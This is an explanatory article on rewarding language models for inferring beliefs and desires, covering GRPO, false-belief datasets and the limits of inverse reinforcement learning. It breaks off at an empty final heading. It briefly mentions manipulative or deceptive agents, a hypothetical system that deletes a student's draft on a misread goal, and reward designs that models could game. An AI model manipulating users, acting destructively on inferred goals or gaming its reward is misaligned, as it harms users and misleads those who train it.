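# Training AI models to infer what others believe and want, and how to reward them for it

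## Inferring beliefs and desires, and training by reward

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge, feelings and other mental states to others and to reason from them. The term goes back to 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists have since tested for it in children. An observer can only infer a person's mental states from what that person saw, said and did. Large language models need to make the same inference whenever a story or a user's request involves someone who knows less than the reader or wants something unstated. Researchers have recently tried to train this ability directly. The model answers questions about what people think or want, a rule scores each answer, and training tries to increase that score, called the reward.

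Developers want models to infer what users believe and want because an assistant that misreads its user gives the wrong help. *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), describes SAMI, an agent that suggests contacts to online students at Georgia Tech and can mistake a student's birthplace for their current city. Developers also want the skill for cooperation, and *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites studies linking deeper reasoning about other minds to efficient cooperation and to negotiation. The same skill would also help a manipulator, and *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) warns of persuasive systems and deceptive agents. A system that stores its guesses about a user's wishes also holds a profile that the user may never have agreed to. Alon and colleagues doubt that human-like social intelligence should be the goal.

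### Sally, Anne and the marble

Many of the tests are based on one short story, of a type that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, which asks what someone thinks or will do when their belief is out of date or wrong.

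The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If she had watched the move, "in the box" would be the right answer, but a respondent who ignored Sally and reported where the marble was would also give it. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) applies this requirement from psychology to conversations. In one example, Kailey goes for a coffee, the others talk about Linda's golden retriever, and the model is asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is. The model has read the whole conversation, so an answer that mentions the retriever shows that it has confused its own information with hers.

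Belief questions can be nested, and the depth of nesting is the question's order. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" is second order. The second answer is also the basket, because Anne knows that Sally was out of the room. The answers differ if Sally peeks through the keyhole without Anne noticing. Sally then thinks the marble is in the box, while Anne still thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generate stories with secret witnesses like Sally in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*.

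He and colleagues go up to fourth order, using stories with five characters and questions about what one thinks another thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. They also report joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also got every lower-order question about the same story right. When they tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in June 2023, joint accuracy fell from near perfect on the question of where the object is to near zero at fourth order. Those models are old, but the pattern explains why later training experiments so often report results by order.

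The marble story also depends on an unstated desire. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket predicts that she will look there only if she wants it back. Anne may have moved the marble to keep it, to tease Sally or to tidy the room, and a complete record of who saw what is compatible with all three motives. In *OpenToM*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) criticise the classic tests for giving their characters no preferences or motives.

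### What tracking can answer

Zhong and colleagues separate questions that pure state tracking can answer from what they call mind questions, where the model has to reason beyond tracking. Tracking means keeping a list, for each character, of where that character last knew each object to be. When something happens, only the lists of the characters who witnessed it change. A second-order question also needs a list for each pair of characters, such as what Anne thinks is on Sally's list. This method fully handles beliefs about location, which is why Sclar and colleagues can have a program do it. In their system, every action, such as entering a kitchen or salting an apple, has hand-written instructions for how it changes the world and each character's beliefs.

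Inferring intentions and attitudes takes knowledge that the record of events does not contain. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a person opening a fridge, which suggests hunger in a home but may suggest stored medicine in a hospital. In an example from Xu and colleagues, Sam loves a rubber duck, but Amy thinks he hates it. She moves it into her own backpack to spare him the sight of it, and Sam, unknown to her, watches. A model can work out that Sam thinks the duck is in the backpack by tracking what he saw. To infer that the duck is now harder for him to get at, it must also know that people do not rummage in each other's bags. Sam probably feels negative about what Amy did, since he likes the duck, saw her take it, and does not know her kind motive. To infer this, a model must first work out what Sam knows and then judge how a person in that position would react.

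Questions about minds differ in the kind of evidence that settles them, and this difference does not match neatly the one between beliefs and desires. The kind of evidence matters a good deal to anyone who has to write down the correct answer. In a story from *CoMMET* (2026), a test that combines text and pictures, a boy's mother thinks he wants a red race car, but he has since seen a blue robot and changed his mind. Because the story states the change outright, a model can work out both what he wants and what his mother thinks he wants by tracking events. Questions about desires are also not always harder for a model. In *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), which asks about characters in conversations, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got 81.9% of first-order desire questions right, against 76.3% for belief and 73.3% for knowledge. Young children also understand desires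 before beliefs.

### Eight datasets

Eight collections of such questions recur in the training experiments. ToMi (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) is the oldest and the closest to the Sally and Anne story. Two of the others add video. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) follows one person around a household. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) has two people interacting, with some of the information only in the video and some only in the text. Both use footage from VirtualHome, a household simulator. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, identifies the synthetic household setting as their main limitation.

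| Dataset | Questions about | Form | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM (He and colleagues) | An object's real location, and beliefs about it up to fourth order | Story; multiple choice | A script that follows every character's actions, plus manual review |
| ExploreToM (Sclar and colleagues) | First- and second-order beliefs and knowledge; present and past states of the world | Story; yes/no, or an object, container or room | A program that tracks states, with no language model involved |
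| ToMi (Le and colleagues) | An object's location now, at the start, and in first- and second-order beliefs | Short template story; short answer | The script that generates the stories |
| FANToM (Kim and colleagues) | What someone who left a conversation believes; who knows a given fact | Conversation; free answer, choice, list or yes/no | Facts generated by a language model, turned into belief answers; crowd workers checked the multiple-choice ones |
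| OpenToM (Xu and colleagues) | Location, how full a container is, how accessible an object is, attitude | Story; two or three possible answers | Graduate students for some questions, rules for the rest |
| ToMATO (Shinoda and colleagues) | Belief, intention, desire, emotion and knowledge, first and second order | Conversation; four options | Thoughts that the role-playing models wrote before speaking, filtered by crowd workers and GPT-4o mini |
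| MMToM-QA (Jin and colleagues) | One person's goals and beliefs | Video and text | The simulation behind the videos |
| MuMA-ToM (*MuMA-ToM*) | Two people's social goals and their beliefs about each other | Video and text | The simulation behind the videos |

Most of these began as tests, and Kim and colleagues say that theirs is not meant for training. Two cautions apply to all the results that follow. First, Zhong and colleagues found that Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM contain shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answers without tracking anyone's mental state. Second, a label from a script or a role-playing model may not measure a mental state.

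### From correct answers to a reward

The simplest way to use such a dataset is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce given correct outputs. The training program gives the model the marble story and the question, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the stored answer, "basket", more probable. It repeats this over thousands of examples. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters this way on 3,200 questions.

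This version of supervised fine-tuning teaches the model only the answer. Teaching it to produce a reasoning trace (the text it writes before its final answer) would also require good traces for it to copy, written by people or a stronger model. Zhong and colleagues decided against that because of the cost.

Reinforcement learning does not need example reasoning traces. The model writes its own reasoning and answer, and a rule called a reward function gives the output a numerical score. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more probable. When the rule is a fixed check, such as matching a stored answer, and needs no human judgement during training, researchers call the reward verifiable. This method had already worked well in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but the check still takes some care. Lu and colleagues' stored answers are single words or short phrases,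 while models tend to reply in full sentences, so they use pattern matching to search the output for the stored answer.

Zhong and colleagues use a very simple reward of up to 2 points. An output earns 1 point for putting the reasoning and the final answer between the required markers, and 1 point if the answer matches the label.

### How GRPO uses the reward

Both these groups trained with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and judges each output against that estimate. GRPO replaces the second network by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers with one another.

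Zhong and colleagues sample eight answers per question. Suppose all eight follow the format and three are right, so that three earn 2 and five earn 1. The mean reward is (3 × 2 + 5 × 1) / 8 = 1.375, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that mean, is about 0.484. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

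$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantage is (2 − 1.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, for a right answer and (1 − 1.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77, for a wrong one. Wrong answers end up below zero even though each earned a point, because every answer in the group earned that point and it cancels out. The scale of the reward cancels out too. The advantages would be exactly the same if the accuracy reward were 2 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, and when Zhong and colleagues changed the scale in this way, their results did not differ.

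The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO limits the size of the step. It computes the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. With a common band of 0.8 to 1.2, a right answer gets no extra reward for becoming more than 1.2 times as probable within one update. An optional penalty also keeps the model close to a frozen copy of its starting point, but Zhong and colleagues switched it off for their text models.

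If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens when a question is too easy or too hard. A model that is right 95% of the time will get all eight answers right in about 66% of groups. The number of answer options also matters. Hi-ToM has 15 options per question, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), so a model that guesses at random will get all eight answers wrong in about 58% of groups. On a yes/no question, random guessing produces a mix of right and wrong answers in more than 99% of groups, so there is almost always an answer to reward, but the reward goes to lucky guesses.

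GRPO applies the advantage to the whole output, including the reasoning, but the accuracy check covers only the final answer. Sound and unsound reasoning are therefore reinforced equally when they lead to the same answer. In the example above, a response that correctly works out what Sally saw and one that rambles and happens to end on "basket" both receive an advantage of +1.29.

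## Why hidden beliefs and desires have no answer key

An accuracy reward works only if someone has stored the right answer. In the marble story, a script can supply it because the script moves the marble and records who is in the room. With a real person, someone has to infer the answer from what the person did or said, and the same behaviour often fits several combinations of belief and desire.

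### A walk to the cupboard

A woman walks across her kitchen to a cupboard. She may want tea and believe the tea is there, or she may want coffee and believe the coffee is there. Both explanations predict the walk equally well, so the walk gives no reason to prefer either.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, apply it to mental states in roughly this form, where *m* is a mental state and *a* is what the person did:

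$$P(m \mid a) \propto P(a \mid m) \cdot P(m)$$

P(m), the prior, is how probable the mental state was before anyone saw the actions. P(a | m), the action likelihood, is the probability of the observed actions if the person had that set of beliefs and goals. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities of all possible mental states add up to 1 gives the probability of the mental state after the observation.

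Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the woman wants tea and a 40% chance that she wants coffee. Whichever she wants, the observer thinks she is equally likely to believe it is in the cupboard or in a drawer. People usually walk to where they think a thing is, so the probability that she walks to the cupboard is 0.9 if she believes her drink is there and 0.1 if she believes it is in the drawer. She walks to the cupboard, opens it, finds coffee but no tea, and goes on to the drawer. The probability that she goes on to the drawer after seeing this is 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.1 if she wants coffee.

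| What she wants, and where she first thinks it is | Prior | Likelihood of the walk | After the walk | Likelihood of leaving the coffee | After both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, in the cupboard | 30% | 0.9 | 54% | 0.9 | 83.8% |
| Coffee, in the cupboard | 20% | 0.9 | 36% | 0.1 | 6.2% |
| Tea, in the drawer | 30% | 0.1 | 6% | 0.9 | 9.3% |
| Coffee, in the drawer | 20% | 0.1 | 4% | 0.1 | 0.7% |

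The walk raises the probability that she thinks her drink is in the cupboard from 50% to 90%, but the probability that she wants tea stays at 60%. The odds between the two cupboard explanations also stay at 3 to 2, because the rule multiplies both by 0.9. A hundred more walks to the same closed cupboard would not change those odds. Leaving the coffee behind raises the probability that she wants tea to 93%.

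The second action was informative because the observer knew what the woman could see when she took it. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) built a task around this in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. An agent starts where it can see only an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until it can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best and settled for Chinese. If it is open, the same path doesn't fit any firm ranking of the cuisines.

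Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate how likely each of an agent's moves was under each of 20 hypotheses, then combined the estimates using Bayes' rule. The hypothesis that the agent prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican food received 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave 1.2% and 1.9% respectively, so its answer barely depended on whether the restaurant was open. Even the better method left 51.6% on the other 19 hypotheses when the restaurant was closed. An answer key would have to mark one of the 20 as correct, unless the reward scored the probabilities that a model states.

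### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied the same problem formally. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. That reward represents what the observed person wants. Calling it the person's goal, R, avoids confusion with the score a language model earns in training. R gives every situation a number, which is higher the more the person likes being in it.

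Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which goals make a given course of behaviour the best possible one. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the derivation. Suppose the person takes action a₁ in situation s. For this to be the best choice, the value of the present situation plus the expected value of what follows must be at least as high for a₁ as for any other action a. The value of the present situation is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

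$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onwards if she keeps behaving as she does, with later rewards usually counting for less.

This is an inequality, so many different goals satisfy it. If the woman can have either drink and takes tea, it requires only that she value tea at least as much as coffee. Values of 10 for tea and 0 for coffee satisfy it, in which case she loves tea and does not care about coffee. So do 10 and 9 (she likes both), −1 and −10 (she would rather have neither), and 0 and 0 (she does not care about either). The answer to "Does she like coffee?" depends on which of these values she holds.

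More observations narrow this down, as long as the person chooses well. An observer could offer the woman coffee or nothing and see whether she takes the cup. Some ambiguity remains, since multiplying every value by five changes none of her choices. This ambiguity is harmless because the order of her preferences stays the same.

Ng and Russell also suggested rules of thumb for choosing a single goal from the region, such as picking the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If values run from −10 to 10, using that rule alone would lead us to conclude from one cup of tea that she adores tea and detests coffee. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, describes recent work that takes a more cautious approach, estimating the whole set of goals that fit and putting off the choice among them. The set better reflects what the behaviour leaves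 uncertain, but a reward based on matching stored answers cannot use it.

### Strange desires or bad planning

All of this assumes that the woman is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They call whatever turns a person's goal into behaviour a planner, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to split it into a planner and a goal. They give three splits that always work:

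| Split | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goal R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Drinks tea |
| Anti-rational, with goal −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Drinks tea |
| Habit, with no goal | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values | Drinks tea |

The same construction works for a person's whole life. In each situation, R is 1 for what she does and 0 for everything else she could have done.

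Watching her for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and all three splits still fit. Any goal fits, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the goal. An assistant that tries to serve her therefore has no safe course of action. Whatever it does, its loss under some goal that fits her behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

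Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, so it gives no reason to reject the second and third rows, silly as they may seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the goal. Running the planner on the goal reproduces the behaviour, so the program for any split that fits the behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. All three splits in the table come close to that minimum, because each consists of the behaviour plus a short instruction such as "take the highest value".

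A realistic account of a person is probably much longer than the splits in the table, so a preference for short programs would favour those splits over it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number shifts a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, for whom, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the sign of both planner and goal also takes only a few extra symbols, so every realistic account has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and consistently acts against that goal.

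Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two weaknesses in the argument. First, program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account has the shortest code. The proofs therefore cover only languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Second, they argue that the realistic account is longer but do not prove it. The claim about the twin does not depend on the realistic account being longer.

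*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, explains this with Bayes' rule. Two theories that make identical predictions keep their relative probability whatever the data, just as the two cupboard explanations stayed at 3 to 2. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions. It matters a great deal for preferences, because a reward for predicting behaviour gives R and −R equal scores, even though an assistant that serves R would do the opposite of one that serves −R.

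Even so, people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. A language model trained on human writing presumably picks up many of these assumptions, which may be why it does not treat the tea drinker as a coffee lover who is terrible at planning. But anyone who designs a reward still has to choose which assumptions to build into it.

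### What the assumptions cost

The usual choice is to assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they take better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action then rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Q(a) is how well the action serves the goal in the long run, and β is the person's rationality level. If Q is 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, a woman with a β of 1 takes tea 73% of the time, and one with a β of 3 takes it 95% of the time. A positive β rules out the anti-rational split, because better actions are never less likely than worse ones. But only the product of β and Q affects the choice, so the woman who takes tea 73% of the time could also have a β of 2 and a preference half as strong. An observer who fixes β in advance therefore also determines how strong her desires appear.

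*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses simulations to compare a fixed β of 1 with a β fitted to the person. The simulated people had biases unknown to the observer, such as short-sightedness and optimism. Fitting β lowered losses overall. But β measures only the noise in someone's choices, while many human errors lean consistently in one direction.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say he underestimated the work and wanted to finish on time. An observer who assumes only random noise cannot distinguish this from the opposite explanation, that he overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

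One remedy is to build a specific bias into the observer's model of the person. If the observer knows that people underestimate how long tasks take, it can correct for that, and researchers have written algorithms for several biases of this kind. But assuming the wrong bias can lead the observer to infer the wrong desires. If it explains the student's behaviour by assuming that he overvalues immediate rewards, it may conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that then deletes his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

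They tried to learn the bias from data instead, which needs assumptions of its own:

- **The person plans in the same way in similar situations.** This is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. It is also not enough by itself, since the twin with the opposite goal still fits.
- **The person is close to optimal.** This removes the twin, but it brings back a weaker version of the assumption that the researchers wanted to avoid.
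- **The observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks.** It can then learn the biases there and apply them elsewhere. But someone has to supply the known cases, so part of the answer key has to exist already.

Shah and colleagues tested the second and third assumptions, each together with the first, on simulated agents moving around a small grid. Some of the agents were overconfident, some too cautious and some short-sighted. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But they had to approximate the planner with a neural network, and the errors this introduced far outweighed the benefit, even when the observer knew some of the goals. The network dates from 2016, so a better one might change this result, but the method would still need the assumptions.

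*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so any improvement to the model helps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the relation between what people want and what they do is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. This is compatible with the 2022 bound on the error. But to use that bound, someone has to know how wrong their model of people is, and to find that out they would again need cases in which they know what people want.

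### What the author decided

Datasets avoid these difficulties by substituting something else for the truth. In a made-up story, the substitute can be the author's decision. If the author writes that Sally wants her marble back, she does, and no further fact about Sally could prove the author wrong. In a household simulation, the programmer gives the character a goal and the software computes actions that serve it, so the label names the real cause of the behaviour.

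A reward based on such labels encourages a model to reproduce the author's conventions. ToMi's script assumes that characters believe an object is where they last saw it, never forget, and never guess that someone might have moved it. A model can lose points for considering how real people reason about absent objects. A simulated character follows whatever planner its programmer chose, so a model trained on its behaviour learns to infer beliefs and desires from that planner's output. The author may also know more than the evidence shows. If a story describes only the walk to the cupboard and the answer key lists "coffee" because the author had that in mind, a model that sensibly answers "tea" loses points.

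Zhong and colleagues found the shortcuts in four of the eight datasets. They advise anyone training models on this kind of question to use real-world data or to audit synthetic data first. But when the data comes from real people, no author can say what those people believed or wanted.

### What readers agree on

A second substitute is to ask several people what the character thinks and keep the majority answer. Xu and colleagues had graduate students label some of the questions in OpenToM, including questions about attitudes that no rule could settle. Agreement filters out careless answers and badly written questions. It is also the natural standard for a model meant to interpret people the way other people do.

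Annotators can all agree and still be wrong, because they see only the same evidence as the model. If a hundred annotators watch the woman walk to the cupboard and each is 60% confident that she wants tea, all hundred will answer "tea". If their confidence is well calibrated, that answer will be wrong in 40% of such cases. Rewarding the model for agreeing with them teaches it to reproduce their prior, not to identify the cases where the woman wants coffee.

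The prior also depends on who the annotators are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 work on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. People disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A model trained on one group's majority answers learns to explain behaviour as that group does.

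### What people say they thought

A person has evidence about what she believes and wants that no onlooker has, so asking her seems the obvious solution. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *ThoughtTrace*. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to use a chatbot for two everyday tasks of their choice, with ten minutes for each. Each person talked to one of 20 language models without knowing which. During the conversation, participants wrote down why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply, in notes the chatbot never saw. The dataset contains 10,174 of these notes from 2,155 conversations.

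The notes often contain things that the messages leave out. In one example, a user sends an ordinary-looking request for help preparing for a trip. The note shows that the user has little experience of travelling abroad and is anxious about it. The chatbot sends a standard checklist, which the user privately finds generic because it ignores the conference that the trip is for. The user then asks for a more structured breakdown, without mentioning that complaint.

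Jin and colleagues then asked three leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, to infer the notes from the conversation. Another language model rated how closely each guess matched the user's note from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, even though the models could usually see the user's next message when they guessed a reaction. According to Jin and colleagues, the scores are low because several reasons or reactions fit the same conversation, and the right one often depends on circumstances that the user never mentioned.

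The accuracy of the notes is harder to establish. They help predict behaviour, which suggests that they contain real information. Access to the notes raised the same three models' average score at predicting a user's next message from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. But writing down a reaction may itself influence what someone sends next. Participants could also add notes at any time, even after the ten minutes were up, so a user could write down a reaction to a reply after answering it.

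Jin and colleagues acknowledge these limits. People who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt clearer intentions or more extreme preferences, because those are easier to describe. The instructions may have added to this effect, since they told participants that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes. The notes also leave out whatever people are not conscious of. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the notes as "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred".

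In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot say accurately what caused their own behaviour. Shinoda and colleagues cite that paper, along with cost and privacy, as a reason not to collect self-reports at all. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they overlook their own biases. The accuracy of a self-report probably depends on what it is about. Someone who says she was looking for tea is more likely to be right than someone who explains why she prefers one brand to another.

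A reward built on self-reports would teach a model to predict what people write about themselves when a researcher asks. That may be close enough for an assistant, since users usually want it to act on their own account of what they wanted. A more practical problem is that 72.2% of the reactions in *ThoughtTrace* are plain approval, so a model that always guessed that the user was satisfied would name the right type of reaction that often.

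Jin and colleagues also used the reports to train a model to write better replies, without requiring it to infer users' thoughts. They took replies that users had privately disliked, had a model rewrite them to address the users' notes, and trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to prefer the new versions. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 22.5% to 48.1%, adjusted for answer style. Training on rewrites based only on what users had said openly raised it to 43.6%. The notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in these conversations, while the messages revealed only 450. This shows that private reactions are valuable for training.

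### What a role-playing model wrote

For ToMATO, Shinoda and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model played both characters in a conversation, each with its own goal and personality. Before each line of dialogue, the prompt ends with an open bracket and the start of a thought, such as "(I want" or "(I think that he/she feels". The model completes the thought, closes the bracket and writes what the character says aloud. The other character sees only the spoken line.

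The hidden thought becomes the correct answer to a question about what the character wanted or felt when saying that line. The three wrong answers are thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation. This keeps all four options similar in style, so their length and wording offer few clues to the correct one. A question stayed in only if GPT-4o mini and a majority of three crowd workers judged it valid.

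These labels have one advantage over human self-reports, because the model writes each thought before the spoken line. The thought can therefore influence the line and can't have been made up afterwards to excuse it. But the prompt requires a desire or a feeling at every turn, whether or not the character would have had one. The thoughts also follow the personality assigned in the prompt. Characters described as neurotic often use the word "worried" in their thoughts, and those described as stable often use "happy".

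A reward built on these labels teaches a model to predict what Llama-3-70B would write as a character's thought. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that it is unfair to compare Llama models with others on ToMATO. Llama 3.1 70B did score highest of the nine models they tested, at 77.9%, but that may simply reflect its size, since the two largest open models in the test were both Llamas.

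Human readers do not fully agree with the key either. Crowd workers who answered 480 of the finished questions matched it on 87.3%. On questions about one character's mistaken idea of another's emotions, they matched it on only 23 out of 32, about the same rate as GPT-4o mini. The other nine might be human errors, as a test of people would normally count them, but they might equally be cases where the readers understood the character and Llama wrote an odd thought. Nothing outside the text can settle which. A model trained on the key would be rewarded for matching Llama's answer in both cases.

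The check by crowd workers and GPT-4o mini also removes thoughts that outsiders found implausible or could not tell apart from the other options, so an outsider can answer the questions that remain. Jin and colleagues removed very little of what their participants wrote, and the participants' notes include many thoughts that the conversation does not reveal. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable, because one offers four options and the other uses free text. But a model trained only on filtered questions gets no practice with people whose words give little sign of what they think, such as the anxious traveller whose first message read like any other travel question.

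## Rewarding correct answers about a character's mind

Most experiments use a reward with the same two parts, wherever the stored answers come from. A format reward checks that the reasoning and the final answer are between the required markers, which the program needs to find the answer in the output. An answer reward compares the final answer with the stored one.

### Three scoring scales

Lu and colleagues give 1 point for correct formatting and −1 for faulty formatting, plus 2 points for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. An output with faulty formatting gets the −2 even if its answer is right. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, give 0.1 points for correct formatting and 1 for a right answer, but check the answer only if the formatting is correct. Zhong and colleagues score formatting and answer independently, with 1 point for each.

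Suppose a model reads the marble story, writes "Sally left before Anne moved the marble" as its reasoning, and answers "basket", with all the markers in place. The table shows the scores for this output and two worse ones.

| Output | Lu and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and "basket", all markers correct | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Reasoning and "box", all markers correct | −1 | 0.1 | 1 |
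| "Basket" between answer markers, no reasoning markers | −3 | 0 | 1 |

When every output has the right markers, the three scales are equivalent, because GRPO cancels out the scale of the reward. They differ in how heavily they penalize faulty formatting. Suppose that out of eight outputs, three are right, four are wrong, and one correctly names the basket but lacks the reasoning markers. On Lu and colleagues' scale, GRPO gives the badly formatted output an advantage of −1.46 and each wrong one −0.56. On Sarangi and Salam's scale, the advantages are −0.93 and −0.73. On Zhong and colleagues' scale, both are −0.77, so omitting the markers is penalized as much as giving a wrong answer about Sally.

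Sarangi and Salam trained with REINFORCE++, which compares each answer's reward with rewards across the whole training batch, whereas GRPO compares it only with rewards for other answers to the same question. With REINFORCE++, the model can therefore learn from a question it answers correctly every time, provided it does worse on the rest of the batch.

None of these rewards depends on what the model writes between the reasoning markers, but asking for reasoning can still help. Zhong and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer directly, using only the answer reward. It scored 78.7% on OpenToM, while the version that reasoned first scored 89.1%. The gap was smaller on ToMATO, where the direct version scored 87.1% and the reasoning version 90.0%.

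### Matching answers and balancing labels

The program that checks answers can be too strict or too loose. If it requires an exact match, it would reject "Sally will look in the basket" when the stored answer is "basket". If it only searches for the word "basket", it would accept "the basket or the box", and training could then teach the model to name several places. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems but make lucky guesses more common.

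Yes/no questions are easy to check, but they work poorly for training when one answer is much more common. If 80% of the stored answers are "no", a model that always says "no" gets the answer reward 80% of the time without using the story. GRPO may then be unable to correct this, because once the model always says "no", all its attempts at a question get the same reward. Lu and colleagues found in early runs that the skewed yes/no answers in ExploreToM seriously impaired learning, so they removed all such questions from the training set.

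A set of only false-belief questions is also skewed, because the right answer always differs from reality, so a model could learn to name a place where the object isn't. Sarangi and Salam kept the yes/no questions in FANToM but added questions about true beliefs and plain facts. They also made 10% of their Hi-ToM training questions factual. For their OpenToM test, they sampled questions so that each answer was correct equally often.

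After training with Sarangi and Salam's reward on 900 questions from one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate on new questions from that dataset. Its accuracy rose from 44.4% to 82.9% on Hi-ToM, from 57.5% to 85.1% on ExploreToM and from 27.0% to 91.5% on FANToM. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 27% of the time could reach 73% just by reversing every answer, and accuracy alone cannot show how much of the FANToM gain came from something like that. The improvements did not carry over to other datasets, and Sarangi and Salam kept that conclusion in a revised version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026).

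### Training on 3,200 questions

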